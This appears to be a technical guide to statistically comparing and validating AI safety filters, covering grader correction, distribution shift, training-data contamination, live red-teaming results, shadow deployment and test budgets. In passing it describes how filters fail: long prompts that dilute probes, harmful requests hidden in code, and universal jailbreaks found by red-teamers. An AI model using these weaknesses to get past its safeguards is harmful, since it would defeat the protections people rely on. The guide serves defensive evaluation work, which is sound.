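Suppose a team wants to estimate a filter's attack success rate. For each attempt, *f* is 1 if the filter allowed the output and the grader called it harmful, and 0 otherwise. The average of *f* over 5,000 attempts is 12%. People then label another 500 attempts from the same source. The grader's labels give 62 successes among these, but the people's labels give 50, because the grader wrongly counted 17 and missed five. Correcting the grader's labels changes the rate by an average of (5 − 17)/500 = −2.4 points, so the corrected rate is 9.6%.

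The standard error is 1.04 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 10%, with a standard error of 1.34 points. Adding the grader's labels therefore makes the result about as precise as 830 human labels would.

The method doesn't assume anything about how the grader errs. Because the team calculates the difference separately for each filter's results, the method also corrects for mistakes that a filter shares with the grader. But the human-labelled outputs must be a random sample from the same source as the rest, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) sets out. If people check only the outputs that the grader called harmful, they never see the harmful outputs it missed, and verification bias returns. The team also mustn't use the same human labels both to improve the grader's instructions and to make the correction.

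A bad grader can make the original method worse than ignoring the grader. If it had been wrong about 100 of the 500 attempts, the standard error would be about 2 points. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the grader's labels a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (grader average on the large set − grader average on the small set)

The team uses only the human labels if λ = 0 and gets the original method if λ = 1. The best λ for estimating an average is the covariance of the human and grader results, divided by (1 + *n*/*N*) times the variance of the grader's results. In the example this is about 0.65, which lowers the standard error to 0.89 points.

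Having people label a random sample of outputs is an inefficient way to choose between two filters when harm is rare. C and D appear to differ by 63 catches, and all of that difference comes from 65 of the 10,000 outputs. A random sample of 500 would include about three of those 65. Labelling the outputs on which the filters disagree is again more efficient. C and D disagree on at most 216 outputs, so labelling about 2% of the 10,000 is enough to show that they catch equally many harmful outputs.

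### Validating a grader before using it

In their guide to log analysis, Dubois and colleagues use the word "scanner" for any automated method of finding a pattern in logs, which includes graders that look for harmful outputs. To check a scanner, they recommend running it first, choosing a validation set from its results, having people label that set, and comparing the two sets of labels.

The validation set should cover every category the scanner can assign, including cases near the threshold and those where the scanner gave an uncertain result. It should also include outputs that the scanner didn't flag, because only those can reveal what it missed. If a category is rare, the team may need to search more logs or write synthetic examples. For subjective labels such as harmfulness, the guide recommends several raters, who ideally don't know the scanner's result or what the researcher expects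 to find.

A set chosen this way has a much higher share of harmful outputs than the stored sample, so some statistics measured on it don't apply to the sample. On 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs, the grader with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 99%. On the stored sample, where 1% of outputs are harmful, its precision would be 49%. Inspect Scout, an open tool for this kind of analysis, reports balanced accuracy, which Meridian Labs' *Workflow* defines as the average of recall and specificity. This grader's balanced accuracy is 97% in both cases, so a team relying on it could miss that about half of the outputs the grader labelled harmful in the stored sample were harmless.

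In the guide's example, a scanner searched the logs of an agent attempting cybersecurity tasks for refusals. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.998 on 400 labelled samples. The text names GPT-5 as the scanner but attributes the score to Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which model the score is for. Only one researcher labelled the samples, because refusals are fairly easy to recognise. Harm is usually harder to judge, so a filter team is unlikely to get a score this high.

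After reading the results, the researchers changed their definition of an indirect refusal and compared the scanner with the same validation set again. This is adaptive reuse, which tends to make the second score too high. The effect could hardly matter here because the score was already near 1, but a team that revises a harm rubric ten times should set aside some human labels to test the final version.

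Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a validation set as an open question. They used a quarter of their data, which would be expensive for a sample of 10,000 outputs. They also advise revalidating the whole setup whenever the model behind the scanner changes, because another model may apply the same rubric differently. A team that replaces its grader partway through a project should therefore regrade the whole stored sample. Otherwise, the scores of older and newer candidates will be based on different labels.

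Scout lets people add labels while viewing a scanner's results, which Meridian Labs describes as often the natural way to create them. But someone who has just read the scanner's verdict and explanation is no longer a blind rater and will probably agree with the scanner too often. Scout also has a view that shows only the transcript, which is better for labeling outputs to compare filters.

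## When the stored sample differs from real use

Even with correct labels, a stored sample can favour the wrong filter if its mix of outputs differs from the mix in real use. Such a difference can change which filter is best, though some differences shift every filter's score without changing the order.

### When harm is rarer than in the sample

A stored sample usually contains far more harm than real traffic, because a team needs hundreds of harmful outputs to measure recall. This doesn't affect recall or the false-positive rate, but it raises a filter's precision (the share of its flags that are correct), just as it raises a grader's. If a share π of all outputs is harmful, a filter with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* has

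precision = π*r*/(π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

A filter with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate has 99.9% precision on a sample that is half harmful. If only one output in 10,000 is harmful in real use, a million outputs contain 100 harmful ones. The filter flags 90 of them along with about 1,000 harmless outputs, so its precision is about 8%.

If all the filters have the same false-positive rate, the one with the highest recall also has the highest precision, however rare harmful outputs are. If their false-positive rates differ, their ranking by F1 score can change with how common harmful outputs are. For example, if filter A has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and filter B has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, A scores 97% and B scores 89% on a sample where half the outputs are harmful. When one output in 10,000 is harmful, A scores 2% and B scores 24%.

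A stored sample usually differs from real use in more than the prevalence of harmful prompts. Hu and colleagues found that dropping the prompt filter and keeping only the response filter cut the share of blocked turns from 52.1% to 9.6% in Microsoft's benchmark, where about half the prompts were harmful. In two days of real traffic, the same change cut it from 0.149% to 0.114%. The relative reduction was 82% in the benchmark but 23% in traffic.

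The two filters together blocked 65 of the benchmark's 632 safe prompts, or about 10%, but false alarms made up only 0.118% of real requests. A difference in prevalence alone would not change the share of safe prompts blocked, so the benchmark's safe prompts were clearly much harder, probably because annotators had written them for a test about sex, hate, violence and self-harm.

### When the mix changes the ranking

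A filter's recall on a sample is an average of its recalls on each type of output, weighted by how common each type is. Here are two invented filters that handle long outputs very differently:

| | Short harmful outputs | Long harmful outputs | Recall if 90% are short | Recall if half are long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| Filter B | 88% | 85% | 87.7% | 86.5% |

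A leads by 3.8 points on the mostly short sample and trails by 9 points on the other sample. If a share *q* of harmful outputs is long, B's lead in points is 25*q* − 7(1 − *q*), so the two filters tie when *q* is about 22%.

The ranking can change here only because each filter is better on one of the types. If B were better on both, it would score higher with any mix of the two. If every output became harder by the same amount for both filters, their scores would fall but their order would stay the same. So a team should first break the results down by type and check whether the same filter is better on every type.

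A stored sample of public data often differs from real use. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared their own filter, LLaDA-Guard, with 12 others on six datasets. LLaDA-Guard had the best average F1 score, 84.91 out of 100, just ahead of WildGuard's 84.83. Each beat the other on three datasets. The average gives all six datasets equal weight, and leaving out ToxicChat would put WildGuard ahead by 87.7 to 86.4. Four different filters came first on at least one dataset.

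*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters in eight fields of use and also found that the best filter depended on the field. A filter that uses GPT-4o did best on social media, while the smaller of two Granite Guardian models did best on finance, law and education. Newer versions weren't always better. Between Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, the F1 score rose from 49.7 to 62.1 on social-media messaging, so a team that tested only on messages would have approved the upgrade, but the score fell from 64.4 to 6.0 on violations of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

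### Reweighting the sample

If the team knows the mix in real use, it can correct for the difference without collecting anything new. Suppose a type makes up a share *p* of the sample and a share *q* of real use. The team gives each output of that type the weight *w* = *q*/*p* and calculates

weighted recall = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is 1 if the filter catches harmful output *i* and 0 if it doesn't. This is importance weighting. It works because multiplying a type's share in the sample, *p*, by *q*/*p* gives its share in use, *q*.

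In the example, the sample of 1,000 harmful outputs has 900 short and 100 long. If half of harmful outputs are long in real use, each short output gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each long one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted recalls are 77.5% for A and 86.5% for B (last column of the table).

But half of each result now comes from only 100 outputs, so the results are less precise. If every output's result has variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ² × Σ*w*ᵢ²/(Σ*w*ᵢ)². An ordinary average of *n* outputs has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

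*n*_eff = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/2,778 = 360. The team's 1,000 labelled outputs give about as much information as 360 outputs with the right mix would. The loss is greater for A, because its results vary most on the long outputs, which are also scarce. The standard error of its weighted recall is 2.5 points, about what 280 outputs with the right mix would give.

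Adding 400 more long harmful outputs, the scarce type, would raise the effective size from 360 to almost 1,300.

Weighting can't correct for a type that is missing from the sample, because *p* is zero and there are no outputs to weight. If 10% of harmful outputs in use belong to a missing type, a filter with 95% recall on everything else could have an overall recall anywhere between 85.5% and 95.5%. Microsoft's benchmark, for example, doesn't cover financial misconduct, so no weighting of it could show how well a filter catches that type. When Kang and colleagues tested the same Microsoft service, Azure AI Content Safety, on requests that break financial rules, it caught none of them.

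The method also requires knowing the real shares. A team can easily count how many ordinary requests are long, but it can't count how many harmful outputs are long without first finding the harmful outputs. The team can still calculate the break-even share, 22% in the example, and consider whether the real share could plausibly be on the other side.

The types must also be narrow enough that each contains only similar outputs. Giving more weight to outputs of 20,000 tokens won't show how a filter handles outputs of 900,000 tokens, even if the team calls both "long". Weights based on length also can't correct for attackers who have since adapted to a different filter.

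The team should weight the harmless outputs too, before it sets the thresholds. Otherwise, candidate filters that had equal false-positive rates on the sample may have very different rates in use.

### From short to long prompts at Google

Kramár and colleagues deliberately tested their cyberattack probes on kinds of data missing from training. They trained on 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. In validation, they set the thresholds on other short prompts, both attacks and harmless ones. For the test, they added long prompts, conversations, jailbreaks and harmless security questions that look like attacks. The ordinary harmless prompts also changed, from topics other than coding in validation to only coding in the test.

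The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000. To make a long attack, the researchers placed a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of public code.

The probe designs differ mainly in how they turn scores for individual tokens into one score for the prompt. An attention probe takes a weighted average over all tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens. A MultiMax probe scores the tokens under several rules and adds up the highest score from each. The probe the team selected for further tests takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

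| Filter | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Best probe from the automated search | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
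| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

The attention probe did better than the MultiMax probe on short attacks but much worse on long ones. At these thresholds, the MultiMax probe misses fewer attacks overall when more than about 6% of attacks are long. Among the language models, Flash Lite missed fewer short attacks than Pro but four times as many long ones.

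Part of the gap between the probes comes from their thresholds. Long prompts dilute the attention probe's average but tend to raise the MultiMax probe's maximum, so a threshold set on short prompts was too high for the attention probe and too low for the MultiMax probe. The attention probe flagged none of the 812 long harmless prompts. A larger MultiMax probe flagged 1.12% of short harmless prompts and 82.14% of long ones. If 1% of traffic were long, its overall false-positive rate would rise to 1.9%. Separate thresholds for long prompts might have narrowed the gap in misses, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

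The attention design can handle long prompts if its training data includes some. Adding them reduced its miss rate to 1.34%, but training took 22 times as much compute. The results on short stored data were therefore a fair warning about that particular trained probe, but they were misleading about the design in general.

The paper gives two different counts of long attacks, 1,718 and 436. All but one of the miss rates on long attacks match whole numbers of misses out of 231, so the real count for most filters was probably 231. In that case, the 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate is 83% to 91% for the attention probe and 1.5% to 6.1% for the selected probe, so the selected probe clearly did better. The interval for the best probe from the automated search is 2.7% to 8.3%, which overlaps the selected probe's.

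Kramár and colleagues also combined all the test sets into one weighted error score and used a bootstrap to compare designs on it. The selected probe beat the attention probe in more than 99.6% of resamples but beat the best automated design in only 51%. These resamples redraw the random seeds used in training and leave the test prompts fixed. The error bars for Gemini cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts. Readers therefore can't use the two kinds of error bar to tell whether a probe is better than Gemini.

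The combined score depends on its weights as much as on the data. It weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and an earlier version weighted them fifty times as heavily. Of the 15 filters scored both ways, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first under the final weights and eighth under the earlier ones, although it made the same mistakes. The attention probe, with its threshold reset to suit the earlier weights, came third while missing 92% of the long attacks, so a team that looked only at the combined score could have deployed it.

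### Outputs from older models

Many filter papers still test on responses that are several years old. Lek and colleagues published in 2026, but one of their three response datasets, BeaverTails, dates from 2023, so it has no responses from models released since then. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, worked with the chip maker NVIDIA on *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which compares recent filters. It avoids old responses only because it tests the filters on prompts alone. The 7,232 prompts come from datasets published in 2023 and 2024, and most are ToxicChat prompts, which people typed into a demo of the chatbot Vicuna.

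Newer generators produce a different kind of harmful output. On ToxicChat, where 13.2% of the prompts were toxic, Hu and colleagues used a grader that labelled only 1.3% of GPT-5's responses as harmful. The responses averaged 438 words, and the researchers warn that both of their filters were designed mainly for short, prompt-like text.

Both filters missed many of the remaining harmful responses. The T5 classifier used on ToxicChat flagged 40 of the 75 responses that the grader labelled harmful. In Microsoft's own set of responses from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, Azure AI Content Safety flagged 16 of the 46 that people had labelled harmful, a recall of 35% (interval 23% to 49%).

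One likely reason is that a well-trained generator refuses blatant requests, so the harmful responses that remain are mostly borderline. In Microsoft's set, 39 of the 46 harmful responses were medium severity, the lowest level that counts as harmful, and the other seven were high severity. More than half of the harmful prompts were high severity. But severity can't be the whole explanation, because the service didn't rate any of the seven high-severity responses as high.

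If the same holds for other filters, recall measured on an older model's outputs will tend to be too high for every candidate. The ranking may also change if one candidate is better at catching blatant harm and another is better at catching borderline cases. A direct test would run the same filters on old and new responses to the same prompts, which neither study did.

A filter's scores can also become less reliable when a different model writes the responses. Lek and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who found filters poorly calibrated and overconfident in that situation. A threshold chosen on the old model's outputs therefore needs checking even if the ranking stays the same.

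The team can keep its prompts and have the current generator answer them again, which would cost $500 for 5,000 outputs in the earlier example. But few of the new answers will be harmful. At GPT-5's rate of 1.3%, collecting 500 harmful outputs would take about 38,000 prompts like those in ToxicChat. At ten cents each, the answers would cost about $3,800, and labelling them would probably cost much more.

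### Filters that trained on the test data

A filter may do well on a stored sample because it was trained on the same examples. Of the 5,654 ToxicChat prompts that Hu and colleagues used, 2,801 were in the T5 classifier's training data. They repeated the analysis on the other 2,853, and the arrangements ranked in the same order on every measure. Response filtering still gave useful answers most often, in 92.6% of turns compared with 85.3% for prompt filtering.

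Subtracting these results from the full ones shows how the classifier did on each half. The table counts the harmful responses that reached the user:

| | Prompts used in training | Prompts not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 38 | 37 |
| Prompt filtering | 4 | 12 |
| Response filtering | 13 | 22 |
| Both | 2 | 9 |

Prompt filtering stopped 89% of the harmful responses on the training half and 68% on the other half. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. We would expect such a gap if the classifier had memorized some of its training prompts, but the evidence is suggestive at most because this is one of several possible comparisons.

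The order stayed the same because every arrangement used the same classifier, so all of them benefited from the overlap. In a comparison with a classifier that had never trained on ToxicChat, only this one would have that advantage. Lek and colleagues kept their test datasets out of LLaDA-Guard's training data, but they note that some of the rival filters' training sets aren't public. Outsiders can't check those sets for overlap.

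Overlap can be hard to spot even in a team's own data. Of the 2,147 long attacks that Kramár and colleagues built, 1,711 contained, among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, a request that also appeared in the short training data. A search for identical prompts would have missed all of them, so the researchers compared the underlying requests and removed the matches. Their automated search for probe designs also used feedback from some long prompts, so the resulting design's low miss rate on long attacks isn't evidence that it works on a kind of data not used to develop it. They retrained the design and tested it on another model and other tasks, where it did well, and concluded that the contamination was not significant.

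Two papers report large drops in performance when filters move from public benchmarks to new prompts. *GuardNet* (2026) tested protectai-v2, a widely used open detector, and reported a perfect F1 score on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, but a score of zero on 200 JBB-Behaviors prompts that the paper describes as unseen. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation, but there are other possible explanations. A score of zero means the detector caught nothing at the threshold used, and a lower threshold would have caught something. A detector built to recognise the wording of attacks might also miss harmful requests made in plain language.

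*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests ten filters and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on prompts that don't come from public benchmarks. It lists contamination as a potential cause, but the new prompts may also be harder, and comparing two different datasets can't separate these explanations. The ToxicChat check comes closer because it compares examples the filter trained on with examples it didn't, all from the same dataset.

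## Checking the chosen filter on fresh outputs

A team that has used stored outputs to choose a filter still doesn't know how good that filter is. Its score is probably too high because the team picked it for scoring well on those outputs, and the attackers were usually trying to beat an earlier filter. The team can test the filter on new outputs that played no part in any decision, which gives a score free of selection bias. It can also run new red-teaming, so that attackers can respond to the chosen filter. Finally, it can run a shadow deployment, in which the filter scores live traffic without blocking anything, to measure how often it would act in real use.

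### New outputs that nobody has used

The team can hold back some outputs from the start of the project or generate new ones at the end. Both are free of selection bias, but only new ones are sure to come from the current generator. The team should settle on the filter, its threshold and the measure of success before looking at any results. If it changes the filter in response to the results, it needs another set of unused outputs.

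Scoring the incumbent on the same new outputs helps explain a drop in the chosen filter's recall. Suppose that recall falls from 94% on the stored sample to 90% on the new one. If the incumbent's recall also falls, from 91% to 87%, the new attacks are probably harder and the chosen filter has kept its lead. If the incumbent stays at 91%, the team has probably overfitted the chosen filter to the stored sample.

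New prompts can also reverse a ranking. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* compared filters on 1,300 public prompts and on 145 that its author wrote for the study:

| Filter | Harmless prompts misjudged | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 8.8% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 8.2% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
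| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 12.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 35.9% | 60.9% | 51.0% |

The paper suggests that LlamaGuard-3-1B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely. But 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful, so a filter that blocks too much will score well on them, and LlamaGuard-3-1B wrongly flags over a third of harmless prompts. The order of the other three filters also reverses, which is more interesting because they have similar error rates on harmless prompts, though each new score has a margin of error of about eight points. The author also wrote the new prompts in styles he expected to get past filters, so they test much more than selection bias. A team that wants to measure only selection bias should draw its new outputs from the same sources as the stored ones.

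### Red-teaming the chosen filter

Cunningham and colleagues ran live red-teaming against four systems in turn. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| System | Model it guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system (separate prompt and output filters) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
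| Exchange classifier (reads prompt and output together) | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final system (probe, then classifier) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the older system's, but it rests on two events. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 226/921 chance, or 24.5%, of turning up against the exchange classifier. The chance that two or fewer did is

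P(*X* ≤ 2) = Σ C(15, *k*) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.25, for *k* = 0, 1 and 2

Comparing the exchange classifier with the older system gives a one-sided *p*-value of 0.25, which is very weak evidence of an improvement. The 95% interval for the classifier's rate runs from about one twentieth to about twice the older system's rate. The same test gives 0.11 for the cascade against the older system and 0.15 for the final system. Pooling the three newer systems gives eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries and a *p*-value of 0.045, but choosing to pool after seeing the counts weakens that result.

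The test assumes that the vulnerabilities are independent, but someone who finds one successful attack will probably submit variations on it. The 13 may therefore come from fewer separate discoveries, which would make the evidence even weaker.

The systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The new rewards and questions described earlier applied only to the last two systems. The sample questions that came with them improved the submissions, so these two systems may have faced better attacks.

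Even the number of queries depends partly on the filter. To leave out people using the programme for other purposes, the researchers counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A weak filter refuses fewer attacks, so this rule could exclude some of the people who attacked it most successfully.

If a new filter halves the older system's vulnerability rate, a team would need to find about 53 vulnerabilities across both systems to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the one-sided 5% level. That would take roughly 1.9 million queries against each system. The combined total is about four times what Anthropic collected for its first two systems. Live red-teaming is less biased than testing on stored attacks, but it is too noisy to rank filters that perform similarly.

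Checking the chosen filter on fresh outputs can find problems that rescoring would miss. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was. Rescoring saved text can't reveal these bugs because it doesn't run the production system.

### Shadow deployment

*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes shadow deployment as the usual first step in putting a new classifier into service. The new classifier runs alongside the existing system, which still makes all the decisions.

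*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker that looks for fabricated content in an AI agent's output. On its first day in shadow mode, a rule against repeated boilerplate fired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately shared, a false alarm that would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the checker then raised no alarms for 26 days. Its offline results were the same before and after the fix, with no false alarms on four clean cases, so those tests could not have revealed the problem.

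Anthropic ran its final system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges.

The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries that were flagged, although Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. Separating false alarms from real attacks would require labels.

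Filters set to refuse equally often on stored conversations can refuse at different rates on live traffic. Anthropic set both its older system and its exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In its first week in production, the older system refused 0.073% of queries, while the exchange classifier refused 0.038% in its first week. Different weeks and different users may explain part of the gap, but a team that has matched its candidates' refusal rates on a stored sample should check the match on live traffic.

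Several candidates can run in shadow mode at once, and because they all score the same traffic, the paired methods still apply. But a shadow deployment can't measure recall unless people or graders also label a sample of the traffic that the filter didn't flag. It also can't show how people respond to being blocked, because the filter doesn't block anything in shadow mode. To learn that, the team can then run a canary deployment, in which the filter acts on a small share of traffic before the team extends it to the rest.

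### Replaying recent traffic

A team can also save recent production inputs and run the filters on them later. Hu and colleagues did this with two days of traffic and found that dropping the prompt filter while keeping the response filter reduced blocked turns from about 224 to 172 and false alarms from about 178 to 140.

When both filters run, either one can block a turn, so removing one can never add a block. The replay therefore adds no evidence for the direction of the benchmark results, although the paper treats it as support. It does measure the size of the change, which was about 52 fewer blocks in 150,454 turns. Those counts need no labels, but the number of false alarms depends on the grader's unvalidated labels. The replay also had no relevance labels, so it couldn't measure how many turns gave users a useful answer.

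Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how well a replay predicts real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The OpenAI researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used graders to estimate the rates of various kinds of misbehavior. After release, they applied the same graders to real traffic. Across 60 comparisons, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst prediction was 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools available to the model. With a perfect simulation, the worst error for that model would have been about 2.5-fold.

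Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted a rise or fall 92% of the time. The figure was only 54% for a set of production prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, which resembles a stored sample of past attacks. But for GPT-5.4, whose rates had often changed little, replay was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

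These results are about models, not filters. Errors of this size would badly distort an estimate of how many harmful outputs a filter will miss each month. They matter less when a team compares two filters on the same replayed traffic, because the same errors affect both filters.

### When a test finds no failures

A good filter may get through a fresh test without a single failure. The 3/*n* limit from the rewriting example is a close approximation at 95% confidence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact upper limit on the failure rate *r* after *n* independent trials without a failure, for any confidence level 1 − α:

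*r* = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. The same formula tells a team how large a test to plan:

*n* = ln α / ln(1 − *r*)

To show with 95% confidence that a filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of chemistry questions, a team needs 2,995 questions and no false alarms. With one false alarm, it would need about 4,740. For the agent checker, 26 days without an alarm do not rule out false alarms on as many as 11% of days, even if the days are independent.

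*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Thoroughness also matters when checking a filter. If a grader detects only 60% of harmful outputs, finding none in 3,000 gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the harmful output rate of 3/(0.6 × 3,000), or 0.17%, instead of 0.1%.

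The limit also applies only to trials like those in the test. In 569,000 queries, participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the cascade, meaning a single attack that draws detailed answers to all eight questions. The limit from the formula would be about five per million queries. But expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. Participants in the programme also found none for the final system, but that result needs the same caution.

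### A budget for forty candidates

Suppose a team has 40 candidates, and each output costs $0.10 to generate, $0.40 to label and $0.001 to score with one filter. One output in five is harmful, and red-teamers cost $100 an hour. The team could spend its money like this:

| Stage | Filters tested | Amount of testing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored sample | 40 | 5,000 outputs | $2,700 |
| New outputs | 3 | 5,000 outputs | $2,515 |
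| Red-teaming | 1 | 200 hours | $20,000 |
| Shadow deployment | 1 | 1 million conversations | $1,000 |
| Total | | | $26,215 |

The team keeps three finalists because the filter that scores highest on the stored outputs may not be the best one. Suppose one filter's true recall is one percentage point higher than that of 39 others, which all have the same recall, and any two filters disagree on 4% of the 1,000 harmful outputs. Under a normal approximation, the best filter scores highest on the stored sample about 54% of the time and places in the top three about 76% of the time. When it does reach the top three, it scores highest on the new outputs about 90% of the time, so the two stages together pick it about 69% of the time.

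Scoring the other 37 filters on the new outputs would cost only $185 more. If the team chose the winner using all 10,000 outputs, it would pick the best filter about 82% of the time, but it would have no unused outputs left to measure that filter. Testing only three filters on the new outputs also makes the result easier to trust. If all the filters were equally good, luck would inflate the winner's new score by about 0.4 points if the team tested three filters and by about a point if it tested forty. In a comparison with the incumbent, a 30-to-10 split of disagreements has an adjusted *p*-value of about 0.007 with three filters and 0.09 with forty.

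These figures assume that the team settled on all forty candidates before using the stored sample. If the team designed some of them using that sample, their stored scores are inflated by different amounts, and the new outputs should get more weight.

### Testing every candidate afresh

The best argument for testing every candidate on fresh outputs is that later stages can't recover a filter the screen has discarded. In the example, the screen discards the best filter about 24% of the time by chance alone. It could also discard a filter that does poorly on stored attacks but would hold up well against people trying to beat it. For filters that rewrite answers or interrupt agents, the stored sample may not contain the outputs needed to compare them.

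Generating and labelling separate outputs for all forty filters would cost $100,200, and red-teaming each one for 200 hours would cost another $800,000. Even that might not produce a ranking, because most of the filters could tie at zero high-risk vulnerabilities. Red-teamers found one in Anthropic's final system in about 1,736 hours. At that rate, they would find none in 89% of 200-hour rounds.

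As a less demanding compromise, the team could attack every candidate with automated tools before dropping any, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did with their safeguards. It could also reserve one of the three final places for a different kind of filter, such as the best probe if the leaders are all text classifiers.

### Retiring a stored sample

A team should stop using a stored sample to rank filters once developers have read the missed attacks and trained on similar ones, or if a new filter's recall drops on fresh outputs while the incumbent's doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting on a limited set of cases. A sample is no longer a fair test if it has leaked into a candidate's training data. The team should also replace the sample if the leading candidates miss so few of its attacks that their order depends on two or three outputs.

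Outside changes can also make a sample out of date. When the generator changes, the team can keep the prompts but needs new outputs. When attackers find a new method, the team needs examples of it. UK AISI expects new ways of evading safeguards to appear during deployment and more people to try them, so it recommends monitoring risk continuously, for example through a standing bounty programme. Such a programme would also supply attacks for the next sample.

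Ordinary traffic changes too, which affects the harmless outputs used to set the thresholds. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. They suspect that the most recent traffic would have given better predictions than the longer period they used.

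*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) points out that a classifier's definition of unsafe content is fixed during training and may differ from that of the company using it. If the company changes its own definition, the team usually doesn't need new outputs. It can relabel the stored ones and rescore every candidate filter.

The team should still keep a retired sample for regression tests on each new version of the filter.
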